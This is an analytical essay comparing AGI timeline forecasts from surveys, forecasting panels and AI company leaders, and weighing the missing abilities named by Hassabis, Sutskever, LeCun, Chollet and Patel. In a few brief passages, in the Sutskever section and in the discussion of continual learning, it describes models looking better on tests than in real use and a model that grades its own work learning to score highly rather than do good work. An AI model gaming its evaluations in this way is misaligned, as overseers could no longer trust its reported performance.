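In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a panel report that included a survey of 475 people. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

The question was about a method, not a date, so this result doesn't show that three-quarters of researchers think AGI is far off. A researcher who expected somebody to invent continual learning in 2028, and AGI to follow in 2029, should have answered "very unlikely", while one who expected ever-larger models to reach AGI in 2080 should have answered "likely".

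The 76% result is good evidence that most respondents accepted the narrow claim discussed earlier, that scaling alone will not be enough, but weak evidence for the broad claim about the whole research programme. We also can't tell from it what respondents thought was missing, or whether they agreed about it.

LEAP's organisers did ask that. In the first wave, panellists named the main cognitive limits of 2025's AI systems, and the institute sorted their answers into seven groups:

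- false statements made with confidence
- shallow reasoning outside mathematics and coding
- poor long-term memory
- difficulty with unfamiliar tasks
- limited ability to judge their own thinking and to go on learning after training
- weakness in the physical world
- poor cooperation with other AI systems.

In January 2031, the institute will ask the panel whether each is still a serious limitation. This comes much closer than the AAAI result to specifying which breakthrough is needed, although each panellist must decide what "serious" means. Continual learning is also in the same category as knowing when to ask for help, though a system could gain one ability without the other.

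### The 2023 survey of AI authors

The survey by Grace and colleagues is much larger than LEAP, but it is now mainly of historical interest because its respondents answered before the first models trained to reason at length. They had all recently published at one of six leading venues for AI research, and about 15% of those invited took part. As reported earlier, they gave even odds by 2047 for every task and by 2116 for every occupation. They also gave a 10% chance that machines would outdo humans at every task by 2027.

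Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to the two questions. With groups this large, average beliefs should have been similar, so the 69-year gap almost certainly comes from the questions themselves. Besides the differences mentioned earlier, the researchers asked the occupations group to name a job likely to be among the last that machines could fully take over, and then asked about all jobs. Someone who has just been thinking about judges or nursery teachers will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and pictures a typical one. This explanation seems plausible, but Grace and colleagues did not test it separately.

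The survey also asked for forecasts in two forms. Some people gave the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and others gave the chance within a fixed number of years. The second form tends to produce later dates. Either 2047 or 2116, quoted alone, therefore reflects the wording of the question as well as what respondents believe about AI.

The answers also changed quickly. In a similar survey a year earlier, the two dates were 2060 and 2164. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a consistent shift towards earlier estimates across expert surveys. These two surveys fit that description, but the shift is less clear over a longer period. In Müller and Bostrom's survey from more than a decade ago, which the review also cites, experts gave roughly even odds of human-level AI by the middle of the century. LEAP's experts now say 2050.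 The definitions differ, but the typical expert date seems to be about the same as it was then, and it is now more than ten years closer.

### Metaculus

The Metaculus medians given earlier, in 2027 and 2030, are much closer to the company leaders' dates. To count as general AI on Metaculus, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test (convincing judges that it is human), assemble a model car, and do well on exam and programming questions. A system could pass all these tests and still not meet LEAP's definition, which requires it to be able to do most office jobs.

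Anyone can join Metaculus, and people who expect AI to change the world soon are probably more likely to make forecasts about it there. But forecasters can revise their answers at any time, so the medians can reflect news sooner than an occasional survey can.

### Leaders and panels on the same milestones

Murphy and colleagues collected forecasts from several company leaders, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of Tesla and xAI. Few of these forecasts match a survey question exactly, so the table pairs the forecasts and questions that are closest.

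| Milestone | Company leaders | Panels |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Altman: probably by January 2029. Hassabis: 2030–2035, possibly the early end | LEAP experts: 2050, if it arrives this century. Superforecasters: 2047, on the same condition. Metaculus: November 2030 |
| AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | Amodei: most likely 2026–2027 | Grace and colleagues: 2047, for every task |
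| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | Hassabis: by about July 2026 | LEAP experts: 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 |
| Jobs in 2030 | Musk: AI and robots will have replaced all of them | LEAP experts: 2% more white-collar jobs in the US than in January 2025 |

Hassabis and the Metaculus forecasters roughly agree about AGI, so the dispute isn't simply between companies and everyone else. The last row is the least direct comparison, because employment depends on much more than what AI can do. A panellist could expect very capable AI by 2030 and still expect employers to take years to reorganise around it.

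### Possible explanations for the gap

Differences in definition could produce a gap of this size, but they can't fully explain this one. A change of wording moved the 2023 survey's answer by 69 years, and the Metaculus and LEAP forecasts for what each calls general AI are about 20 years apart. But Amodei's "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" is roughly as demanding as LEAP's definition of AGI, and his date is more than 20 years earlier.

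Optimists may be more likely to join AI companies, as Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested. But Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely significant differences between industry experts and the other groups, which counts against the idea that working in the industry is enough to produce Amodei's dates. Only 57 industry participants came from a recruitment list of 1,640, though, and they may not be typical. Certain kinds of people may also be more likely to answer surveys. Murphy and colleagues cite an earlier survey whose respondents were less experienced and less cited than the people who did not reply. Respondents of that kind tended to give earlier dates, so a fuller response might have widened the gap between the survey dates and Amodei's.

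The effect of incentives on forecasts is harder to test. A commenter on the forum post *The case for AGI by 2030* called company heads' forecasts weak evidence, noting that Amodei said in 2023 that something like AGI was two to three years away, and said the same twenty months later. Many industry employees also gain if investors believe in rapid progress, yet LEAP's industry members answer much like its economists. Perhaps the incentive affects what leaders say in public more than what people in the industry believe.

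There is some evidence that access to new models affects forecasts. In LEAP's eighth wave, experts forecast results on METR's time-horizon test, which measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This meant that 84% of the rise expected by the end of the year had happened within 18 days. Anthropic had given the model only to selected organisations, so most panellists could not have tried it. But early access gives a head start of only months, far less than the gap of about two decades in AGI forecasts.

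The leaders' forecasts differ from the 2023 survey's partly because the survey's answers are out of date. This explains much less of the gap between the leaders and LEAP, because LEAP's experts gave the 2050 date in spring 2026, after seeing reasoning models and capable coding agents but before that autumn's mathematical proofs.

Part of the gap therefore looks like real disagreement. One LEAP panellist argued that when AI speeds up most of an activity, the remaining steps become more important, much as the Suez Canal would become a worse bottleneck if world shipping suddenly grew. People who accept that argument will expect the last few abilities that only humans have to delay automation for a long time, while people who extrapolate from recent progress, as Amodei does, will expect AI to match those abilities soon too.

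The panel's forecasts also varied widely around the median. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. On the Millennium Prize question, a quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less.

### How earlier forecasts have turned out

That question is now the clearest test of the panels. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven math problems, each with a $1 million prize. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The community behind Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check, certified the proof the next day.

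The 2023 survey's estimate for a problem of this kind was 2050. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the LEAP forecasts in the table, which 277 experts made between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Those forecasts reach a 50% chance in the late 2030s. AI reached this level in about 2026, far sooner than the typical member of either group expected. Hassabis had predicted the timing correctly in January 2025, when he said that his company was close to solving one of the problems and that it would take a year or a year and a half.

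Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this doesn't prove that LEAP's forecast was unreasonable. Some panellists also gave low numbers because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. The official answer for 2027 could still be "no", because it depends on a report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, and on whether a panel of mathematicians judges that AI's part was essential.

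Panellists with low forecasts often argued that language models could not do this kind of creative work and that it would need entirely new architectures. One cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025, "We're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems. Panellists with high forecasts understood the problem better. They pointed out that mathematics is verifiable and expected gradual improvements to language models to be enough, especially with tools such as Lean.

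Superforecasters did no better than the experts here, and their forecasts were broadly similar. Superforecasters' reputation rests on predictions over much shorter periods. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that they could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. That is little evidence that they can predict events as far off as 2047. AI systems now do about as well on short-range questions. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by a margin too small to be statistically significant.

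The panels do not seem to have been too cautious about driverless cars. LEAP's combined expert forecast is that they will provide about 7% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027. When the institute surveyed the experts, Waymo was providing 250,000 rides a week, or 0.27% of the total. Fortune reported that by November 2026 Waymo was providing more than 500,000 a week, which is about 0.5% if the total has stayed the same. Driverless rides would have to grow more than tenfold in about a year to meet the forecast.

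LEAP's experts have underestimated progress in mathematics and software and, so far, overestimated progress in self-driving cars on real streets. If AGI follows the same pattern, 2050 may be too late for the technology but about right for its effects on most workplaces. However, the faster-than-expected progress came in fields where a computer can check the answer, and much of the work in LEAP's definition of AGI can't be checked this way.

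## The missing pieces named by Hassabis, Sutskever and LeCun

The AAAI result doesn't show what researchers think is missing from current methods, but three leaders in the field have been more specific. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind mainly cites memory and continual learning. Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence thinks that models generalise badly, and Yann LeCun of AMI Labs thinks that language models are the wrong kind of system. Their predicted dates also differ widely.

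### Hassabis on memory and continual learning

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He no longer runs DeepMind day to day. In August 2026 he became its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026).

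In an interview with the newsletter Big Technology, Hassabis said that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" before AGI. He suggested continual learning, better memory and more efficient context windows. A context window is the amount of material a model can take into account at once, and by "efficient" he meant storing only what is important. In April 2026 he gave a slightly different list, which Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* summarises as continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency. Reasoning is on the list because models that solve difficult mathematical problems still make basic logical mistakes.

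Hassabis qualified his statement that AGI needs a breakthrough with "maybe", which people who quote him tend to leave out. He also told Big Technology that the techniques already in use had "plenty of headroom", so he was not predicting that progress would stop until somebody made a discovery.

In December 2025 he said that AGI could be five to ten years away, which means between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. By October 2026 he expected it within two to three years, so in late 2028 or 2029, and said "I'm updating nearer and nearer", according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. In ten months, the early end of his range moved forward by about two years and the late end by about six. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, and he doesn't appear to have relaxed this demanding definition to get the earlier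 date.

His reasons for changing his mind are less clear. Tom's Guide attributes part of the change to progress with agents, not to a solution to any of the problems on his list. He also acknowledged using some of his urgent language to get governments and the public to take AGI more seriously, which is a reason to treat the exact dates with some care.

One might object that nobody can be confident of solving several old research problems in three years. If each of the four items on Hassabis's April list had an independent 80% chance of being solved by late 2029, the chance of solving them all would be only 41% (0.8⁴). They are probably not independent, because a model with a better memory might also be more consistent, which would raise the chance. But anyone who accepts the list and still expects AGI by late 2029 has to be very confident about each item, think that one advance would solve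 several, or think that AGI could arrive with some of them only partly solved.

Hassabis has proposed a test for AGI, which The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) calls the Einstein Test. Researchers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A system probably could not pass by repeating what it had read, but the bar is much higher than most people would set for "human-level", since only one person has ever passed it.

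A system might fail the test for lack of data, because there is far less text from before 1911 than on the whole internet. The test also doesn't measure the abilities on Hassabis's list. A system might pass the test by deriving general relativity in one long stretch of reasoning and remember nothing afterwards. Another might fail it because it can't come up with a new theory of gravity, even though it can learn a job as well as any employee.

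The best evidence of 2026 against needing a breakthrough in memory comes from a mundane software change. The low scores of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games, had puzzled the company. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning as it played and turned on compaction, which condenses older material to make room for new. With the two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

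OpenAI had not retrained the model, so at least some of what looked like a missing ability came from poorly chosen settings. Compaction is also close to what Hassabis asked for when he said a system should store only what is important. However, the result is about remembering what happened earlier in a game. It does not show that a model can get better at a job over several months, so it barely changes the case for continual learning.

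The mathematical proofs of 2026 are evidence against Hassabis's point about reasoning, though he does not seem to regard proofs as the final test. At a summit in Dublin in October, he said that the new mathematics people develop while working on a famous problem is sometimes "more valuable than the solution", according to Cybernews' *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin*. This fits the Einstein Test, which requires a new theory, not just an answer to a question someone else has posed.

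### Sutskever on generalisation

Sutskever, one of the people who did most to advance scaling, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling was ending (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He had helped create AlexNet, the network that set off the modern boom in deep learning, and later co-founded OpenAI. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* credits him with the idea that ever-larger models would bring huge jumps in ability. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence (SSI).

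Sutskever divides recent AI research into two periods. From 2012 to 2020, researchers tried many ideas to see what worked. From about 2020 to 2025, they had a recipe, pretraining, that reliably gave better results with more data and computing power. Companies liked this because it was a low-risk way to spend money. But the supply of data is finite, and he does not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, although it would certainly make a difference. He therefore thinks the field is back in an age of research, this time with very big computers.

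Sutskever makes the narrow claim discussed earlier, that scaling alone will not suffice. His deeper claim is that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they are much worse at applying what they have learned to new situations.

Sutskever started from the puzzle that models do very well on hard tests yet make strange mistakes in ordinary use. A model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, and when told about the second, bring back the first. He suspects that companies design some of their reinforcement learning with the tests in mind. Unless models generalise well enough for this practice to improve their work on related tasks too, they will look much better on tests than they are in ordinary use.

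Sutskever compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. A second student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, because that student seems to have some general talent rather than just a large stock of memorised techniques. Sutskever thinks models are a more extreme version of the first student.

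Sutskever accepts that evolution gives people a head start in vision and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, an example he credits to LeCun, but the teenager's eyes and brain evolved over hundreds of millions of years in which survival depended on seeing and moving. Evolution had no time to prepare anyone for mathematics or coding, yet people also learn those quickly and reliably. He concludes that people may have "better machine learning, period".

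I find this part of the argument fairly persuasive evidence that a better method exists, but it doesn't show that the method is easy to find. General-purpose learning might have taken a very long time to evolve, as eyes did. Sutskever also said that neurons might do more computing than people think, which would make them harder to copy.

One candidate for the missing method is a value function, which estimates during a task how well things are going. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score. People can often tell sooner. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something has gone wrong, and a learner driver can sense when they are driving badly. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he thinks anything they can do is also possible without them, only more slowly, so they are not his answer to the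 generalisation problem. He has opinions about the answer, but told Patel that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely" and that this was one he could not discuss freely.

When Patel asked how long it would take to build a system that learns as well as a human and then becomes superhuman, Sutskever said "5 to 20" years. Counted from November 2025, that is late 2030 to late 2045. He didn't say how confident he was in this range, so the midpoint isn't necessarily his median. He also has an unusual idea of superintelligence, something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. A system could therefore meet his description some time before it was better than the best humans at virtually everything.

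Sutskever predicted that current approaches would "go some distance and then peter out". They had not petered out by December 2026, and the year's proofs went far beyond what most people expected when he said it. But he did not say how far "some distance" was, so his prediction could still come true.

Even if Sutskever is right that models generalise badly, he could be wrong about what that implies. A company could make up for its models' slow learning by giving them an enormous amount of practice on nearly every valuable task. Whether that works depends on how many tasks are too rare, too new or too hard to grade. If AI research is not one of them, models that generalise badly might still help find the method he is looking for.

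### Chollet's benchmark

The AI researcher François Chollet similarly regards intelligence as the ability to learn new things efficiently, rather than as a large collection of skills. He devised the ARC-AGI benchmarks to measure this ability. In the first two versions, a system sees a few examples of a visual puzzle, works out the rule and applies it to a new case. The *Leaderboard* of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks, describes the third version as a test of whether agents can adapt to unfamiliar interactive environments. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by trying things.

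This is a much better test of Sutskever's claim than a mathematics exam, and AI systems have improved at it very quickly. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on games that are not fully public, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used the standard harness, software that connects the model to the games and lets it keep notes as it plays. With OpenAI's own adapter, Astra scored 99.9%. It beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels and took on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than people, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

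Results from the foundation's annual contest support the same conclusion. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry on the second version scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. The winner on the third version scored 72.56%. These systems can run offline, so their success did not depend on access to a leading company's model.

Astra can work out an unfamiliar game in half as many moves as a person, which is probably the strongest evidence against Sutskever's claim that models learn much worse than people. He could reply that Astra is like the first student. Developers can practise on the published games and build others like them, and a model that has seen thousands of puzzle games may find the next one less new than a person does. The result also shows only that Astra learns fast after an immense amount of training, while Sutskever was comparing the whole learning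 process, in which a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model has.

The 37-percentage-point gap between Astra's two scores is harder to interpret. Live Science reports that many researchers criticised the adapter because rival developers cannot use it. That criticism is fair when comparing companies, but it matters less when assessing whether current methods can do the task, since those methods include the software around a model.

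OpenAI's Greg Brockman suggested at Astra's launch that people might look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived. ARC Prize disagreed, correctly pointing out that its games are closed and deterministic (the same action always has the same effect) and do not capture the complexity of the real world. But its benchmark was designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, and it lasted about six months before a model got nearly everything right. That is a reason to be less confident that the next such benchmark will last for decades.

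### LeCun on world models

LeCun won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and was Meta's chief AI scientist for roughly 12 years. He left in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a startup with $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). His disagreement with the leading companies goes further than Sutskever's. At the RAISE summit in July 2026, he explained why he considers large language models a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

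LeCun wants to build AI around a world model, which predicts how the world will change and what effect an action will have. A toddler knows that a cup pushed off a table will fall, and did not learn this by reading. Text describes such things only patchily, because writers assume their readers already know them. Video contains far more of this information, but it is hard to learn from video the way language models learn from text. A language model can assign a probability to each possible next word, but a video has far too many possible next frames for that, and most of the differences between them don't matter. Nobody can predict where each splinter of a breaking cup will land, and a system built to predict this would waste most of its computation.

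LeCun's solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the next scene and not the scene itself. In a simple version with actions, it works as follows:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the present scene into a list of numbers, *s*.
2. A second network, the predictor, takes *s* and a proposed action and predicts the list for the next scene, *p*.
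3. The encoder turns the real next scene into its own list, *t*.
4. Training adjusts the networks to make the distance between *p* and *t* smaller.

Because the system only has to predict the summary, the encoder can leave out the splinters and keep the fact that the cup breaks. But the encoder could also leave out everything and give the same summary for every scene. The predictions would then be perfect but useless, a failure researchers call collapse. Designers prevent it with extra rules, such as a penalty for summaries that vary too little from scene to scene.

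Once trained, such a model can plan. It predicts the results of many possible sequences of actions from the present scene and picks the one whose result is closest to the goal. A person might similarly imagine moving a sofa through a doorway before lifting it.

The idea is plausible, but it has produced far fewer results so far than language models have. Tech Times reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May 2026 supported the theory behind JEPA but showed that current models are brittle.

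GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are also evidence against LeCun's view. To play an unfamiliar game well, a system has to work out how the game's world responds to actions, and Astra comes from the line of models that he calls a dead end. But these worlds are about the easiest to model, because they are simple, two-dimensional and deterministic. A system can predict every detail and never has to decide what to leave out. The results are weaker evidence about physical settings such as kitchens and building sites, where LeCun's argument is strongest.

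That may not help LeCun much on superintelligence, which is about *cognitive* tasks. A system could be far better than any human at mathematics, law and AI research and still be very bad at loading a dishwasher. He also has to claim that good thinking in general depends on the sort of understanding that comes from the physical world. The proofs of 2026 make this hard to believe for mathematics, though it could still be true of engineering or laboratory science. Like the AAAI question, his claim is about which approach would work, not when it would succeed.

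### Which of these claims can be tested

All four men name a missing ability, but only Chollet clearly says what would show that someone had found it.

| Missing piece | How specific it is | What would show it had been found | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis: continual learning and memory | Named abilities | The Einstein Test is for AGI as a whole, not for these | AGI in late 2028 or 2029 |
| Hassabis: reasoning and consistency | Named, but with no acceptable error rate | As above | As above |
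| Sutskever: human-like generalisation | Named ability, secret method | No agreed test | Late 2030 to late 2045 |
| LeCun: world models | Named ability and a published method | No agreed test | None follows from the claim |
| Chollet: efficient learning in new environments | Named ability | Human-level efficiency on ARC-AGI-3, for simple games | None follows from the claim |

The others would not be hard to turn into proper tests. LeCun's driving example could serve as the test for world models. A developer could give a system with no special training in driving ten hours of practice in a car, and see whether it drove as well as a teenager with the same practice. To test generalisation, a developer could invent a programming language, teach it to a model and some students with the same short course, and compare them on problems unlike those in the course.

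*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, August 2026) reported a rumour that SSI was preparing a model that updates its weights while people use it. SSI does not appear to have released one yet. If it does, outsiders will be able to check whether the model learns faster than its rivals, which would provide much better evidence than SSI's secrecy allows now.

Whether someone thinks a breakthrough is necessary is a poor guide to when they expect AGI. Hassabis and Sutskever both believe something important is missing, yet Sutskever's range of dates begins after Hassabis's ends. Hassabis's range is now close to Altman's forecast of early superintelligence in 2028, although Altman thinks his company already knows how to build AGI.

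All of these men have built something based on their diagnosis. Sutskever and LeCun both need investors to believe that larger rivals are taking the wrong approach, since neither can outspend them on the usual one. Sutskever told Patel that great ideas have often needed little computing power, and pointed out that AlexNet used only two graphics chips. This is true, but as the head of a small laboratory he also has an interest in people believing it. In July 2026 Nvidia invested $5 billion in SSI, which Xataka takes as a sign that the research is making progress. That may be right, but Nvidia had another reason to invest, because it sells the chips that SSI needs.

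There is some evidence that they mean what they say. Sutskever turned down Meta's offer to buy SSI when SSI was raising money at a $32 billion valuation, and LeCun criticised language models while he still worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on them. Google sells language models and also funds research into what might replace them, so Hassabis would do well whether or not the missing pieces turned out to be large. Employers' interests therefore probably affect his diagnosis less than Sutskever's or LeCun's.

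## Dwarkesh Patel's argument about learning on the job

In 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast host who interviewed Sutskever, argued that AI would not replace office workers until it could learn on the job as they do. Patel is not an AI researcher, but his claim that a breakthrough is needed is easier to test than most researchers' claims because he gave a date by which he thought this was as likely as not. In November 2026 he said he expected superintelligence by 2030. By his own account AI still can't learn a job the way his staff do, so he must have had some other reason to change his mind.

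### What an employee keeps and a model loses

Patel (2025) set out the argument in June of that year, using his own video editors as an example. They became very good by noticing small things about what his audience liked, what excited him and how they could work faster. Nobody had to design a training programme for each of these lessons, and the editors remembered them from one day to the next.

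A language model also adapts to the person using it, but not for long:

1. A session begins. The model has its weights, which stopped changing when training ended, and an empty context window.
2. The user's instructions, drafts and corrections collect in the window. The model processes them before each reply, so its replies can improve. When Patel wrote essays with a model, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs and then became good, once it had his rewritten versions to go on.
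3. If the window fills up, the software drops older material or condenses it into a summary.
4. The session ends and the software clears the window. The weights are the same as before, so the next session starts from the beginning.

Patel compared this to a strange way of teaching the saxophone. A student plays until her first mistake, then the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

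A bigger window helps only to a limited extent. In six months of full-time work, or about 1,000 hours, an editor who only listened to people talk at 150 words a minute would hear 9 million words, or roughly 12 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). A window of a million tokens would hold the first two weeks. Summaries save space but lose detail. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid a hard-won improvement to a program because the summary had left out the reason for it.

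### Why changing the weights is hard

The obvious remedy is to let the weights change while the model works, as they do in training. One problem is that the same weights serve many skills. Suppose a single weight, *w*, serves two tasks, with an error of (*w* − 1)² on the first and (*w* − 3)² on the second. Training on both together settles at *w* = 2, where each error is 1. If the model then trains on the second task alone, *w* moves to 3, and the second error falls to 0 while the first rises to 4. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A real network has billions of weights, and some setting of them may well suit both tasks, but training on the second task alone does nothing to find it.

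Models also learn slowly. Training usually makes small changes over many examples, while an employee may need to be told only once. Larger changes would teach the model faster but also make it forget more. Training also requires feedback on whether the model did well. A comment such as "this bit drags" is hard to turn into a reward, and a model that grades its own work may learn to produce work it grades highly, whether or not it is good.

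Learning on the job also poses a practical problem, because companies serve millions of people with the same weights, and a full copy for each customer would be very expensive. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) makes this much cheaper by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. For a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, which has 100 million entries, the addition might be the product of a 10,000-by-16 grid and a 16-by-10,000 grid, which together have only 320,000 entries. But companies also replace their models every few months. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Mowshowitz asked what happens to what a model has learned on the job when its successor arrives.

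### The dates Patel gave in 2025

In the June essay, Patel said he would take an even bet that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts by email, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He would also take an even bet that by 2032 AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His test was whether an AI video editor would, after six months, understand his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would.

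He also thought that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped that day. Models could already rewrite transcripts and pick out clips for him, but he rated them five out of ten at these tasks and still paid a person to do them.

The 2032 date was close to a date for superintelligence. Copies of a model could pool their memories, unlike human editors, so a model that learned on the job might soon know how to do every job in the economy. Patel thought it could in effect become superintelligent without any further advance in methods. He also thought superintelligence in 2028 was plausible enough to prepare for. He expected the chance of AGI in any one year to fall sharply after 2030, because the computing power used in training had been growing more than fourfold a year and could not keep growing that fast. Five more years at that rate would mean at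 least a thousandfold increase.

Patel (2025) made a second argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, about how AI companies were spending their money. He described a supply chain of firms that build training environments, which are practice versions of tasks such as navigating a website or building a financial model in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they may use. He argued that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, this rehearsal is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close.

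Patel illustrated the point with a dinner conversation. A biologist said her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thought the researcher had missed why people are worth hiring. He argued that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and has many other small tasks, some new that day, and that building a training pipeline for each one would never be worthwhile.

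The point about jobs is strong, but the inference from the companies' spending is weaker. A company that saw a 50% chance of a human-like learner within three years would still build environments if they paid for themselves within a year. The spending shows that companies are not counting on such a learner within months, but it is weak evidence about whether they expect one by 2030.

Patel now thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years, which means late 2030 to late 2035. He expected AGI, which he defined as the ability to fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, "in the next decade or two". He also predicted a lot of progress on continual learning by 2030, and that he would then find that something else was missing. That prediction weakens his claim. The ability he named in June was specific and came with a test, but if passing the test would only reveal another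 obstacle, part of the claim is unspecified.

### Replies to the 2025 essays

Zvi Mowshowitz thought that much of the problem was a lack of effort. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he pointed out that if a few rewritten paragraphs teach a model Patel's style, Patel could give it a collection of them at the start of each session. A programmer can write the reason for an improvement into the code itself, where the model will find it later. LoRA and occasional retraining could handle preferences. He added that people are also expensive to train, and that many employees aren't worth their salaries for years. He was inclined to take the other side of both of Patel's bets, presumably meaning that he expected both abilities sooner.

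These suggestions would probably help with writing style, where a person can show the model what is wanted. They help less with skills that nobody has put into words, because someone first has to notice what the model should remember. Mowshowitz admitted he did not know whether the comments in code worked yet. He answered the saxophone example by saying that, with enough work, he could program a robot to play one, but Patel had said employers could not afford that kind of special effort for each skill.

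Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected the gap to close gradually. He thought that people learn on the job mainly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. He thought models were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but that these were differences of degree and were shrinking. He also thought that a little fine-tuning would solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that nobody had yet turned it into an easy-to-use product.

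Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations over a lifetime, and he expected companies soon to use 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many, in a single training run. If a model could learn as much as a person does from the same amount of computing, he argued, it would become vastly superhuman almost at once. He therefore expected AI to automate AI research before it matched the best people at learning on the job.

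In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, a reader countered Patel's December argument by suggesting that practice in enough different environments might teach a model how to learn, eventually making such practice unnecessary. The reader proposed checking whether models trained on more environments pick up new tasks faster once in use, without further training, which is a good test because either result is possible.

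Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, gave the reply that matters most for dates. He put even odds on continual learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel did, though they agreed about most other things. He expected AI to take over coding and then the rest of AI research, after which inventions that had seemed as far off as 2032 would arrive later in the same year. In December 2025, Patel rejected this argument as "super implausible". He said people had been trying to find the algorithm for AGI for most of a century, and he could not see how a system without a child's ability to learn would find it.

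### Memory and learning in 2026

Some of the progress in 2026 came from better use of the context window. The settings change that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's puzzle-game scores supports Mowshowitz's view that people were underusing existing models, at least for short tasks.

Products also took over parts of the work Patel had complained about. In a sponsor message printed with *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he described how his team uses Grok Bot, an agent made by xAI. When his editor posts a rough cut, the agent opens the transcript and matches Patel's notes to the moments they refer to. Because this is an advertisement, his praise for the product is weak evidence of its quality. But it shows how the work was divided in September 2026, with the agent doing a well-defined chore and a human still editing.

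Other researchers want to change how the weights themselves are updated. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded a company called Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They argue, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it always needs updating. Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm named continual backprop, which regularly resets a few of a network's least useful units so they can learn something new. He has a company to promote, and curing forgetting wouldn't solve the problems of slow learning and vague feedback.

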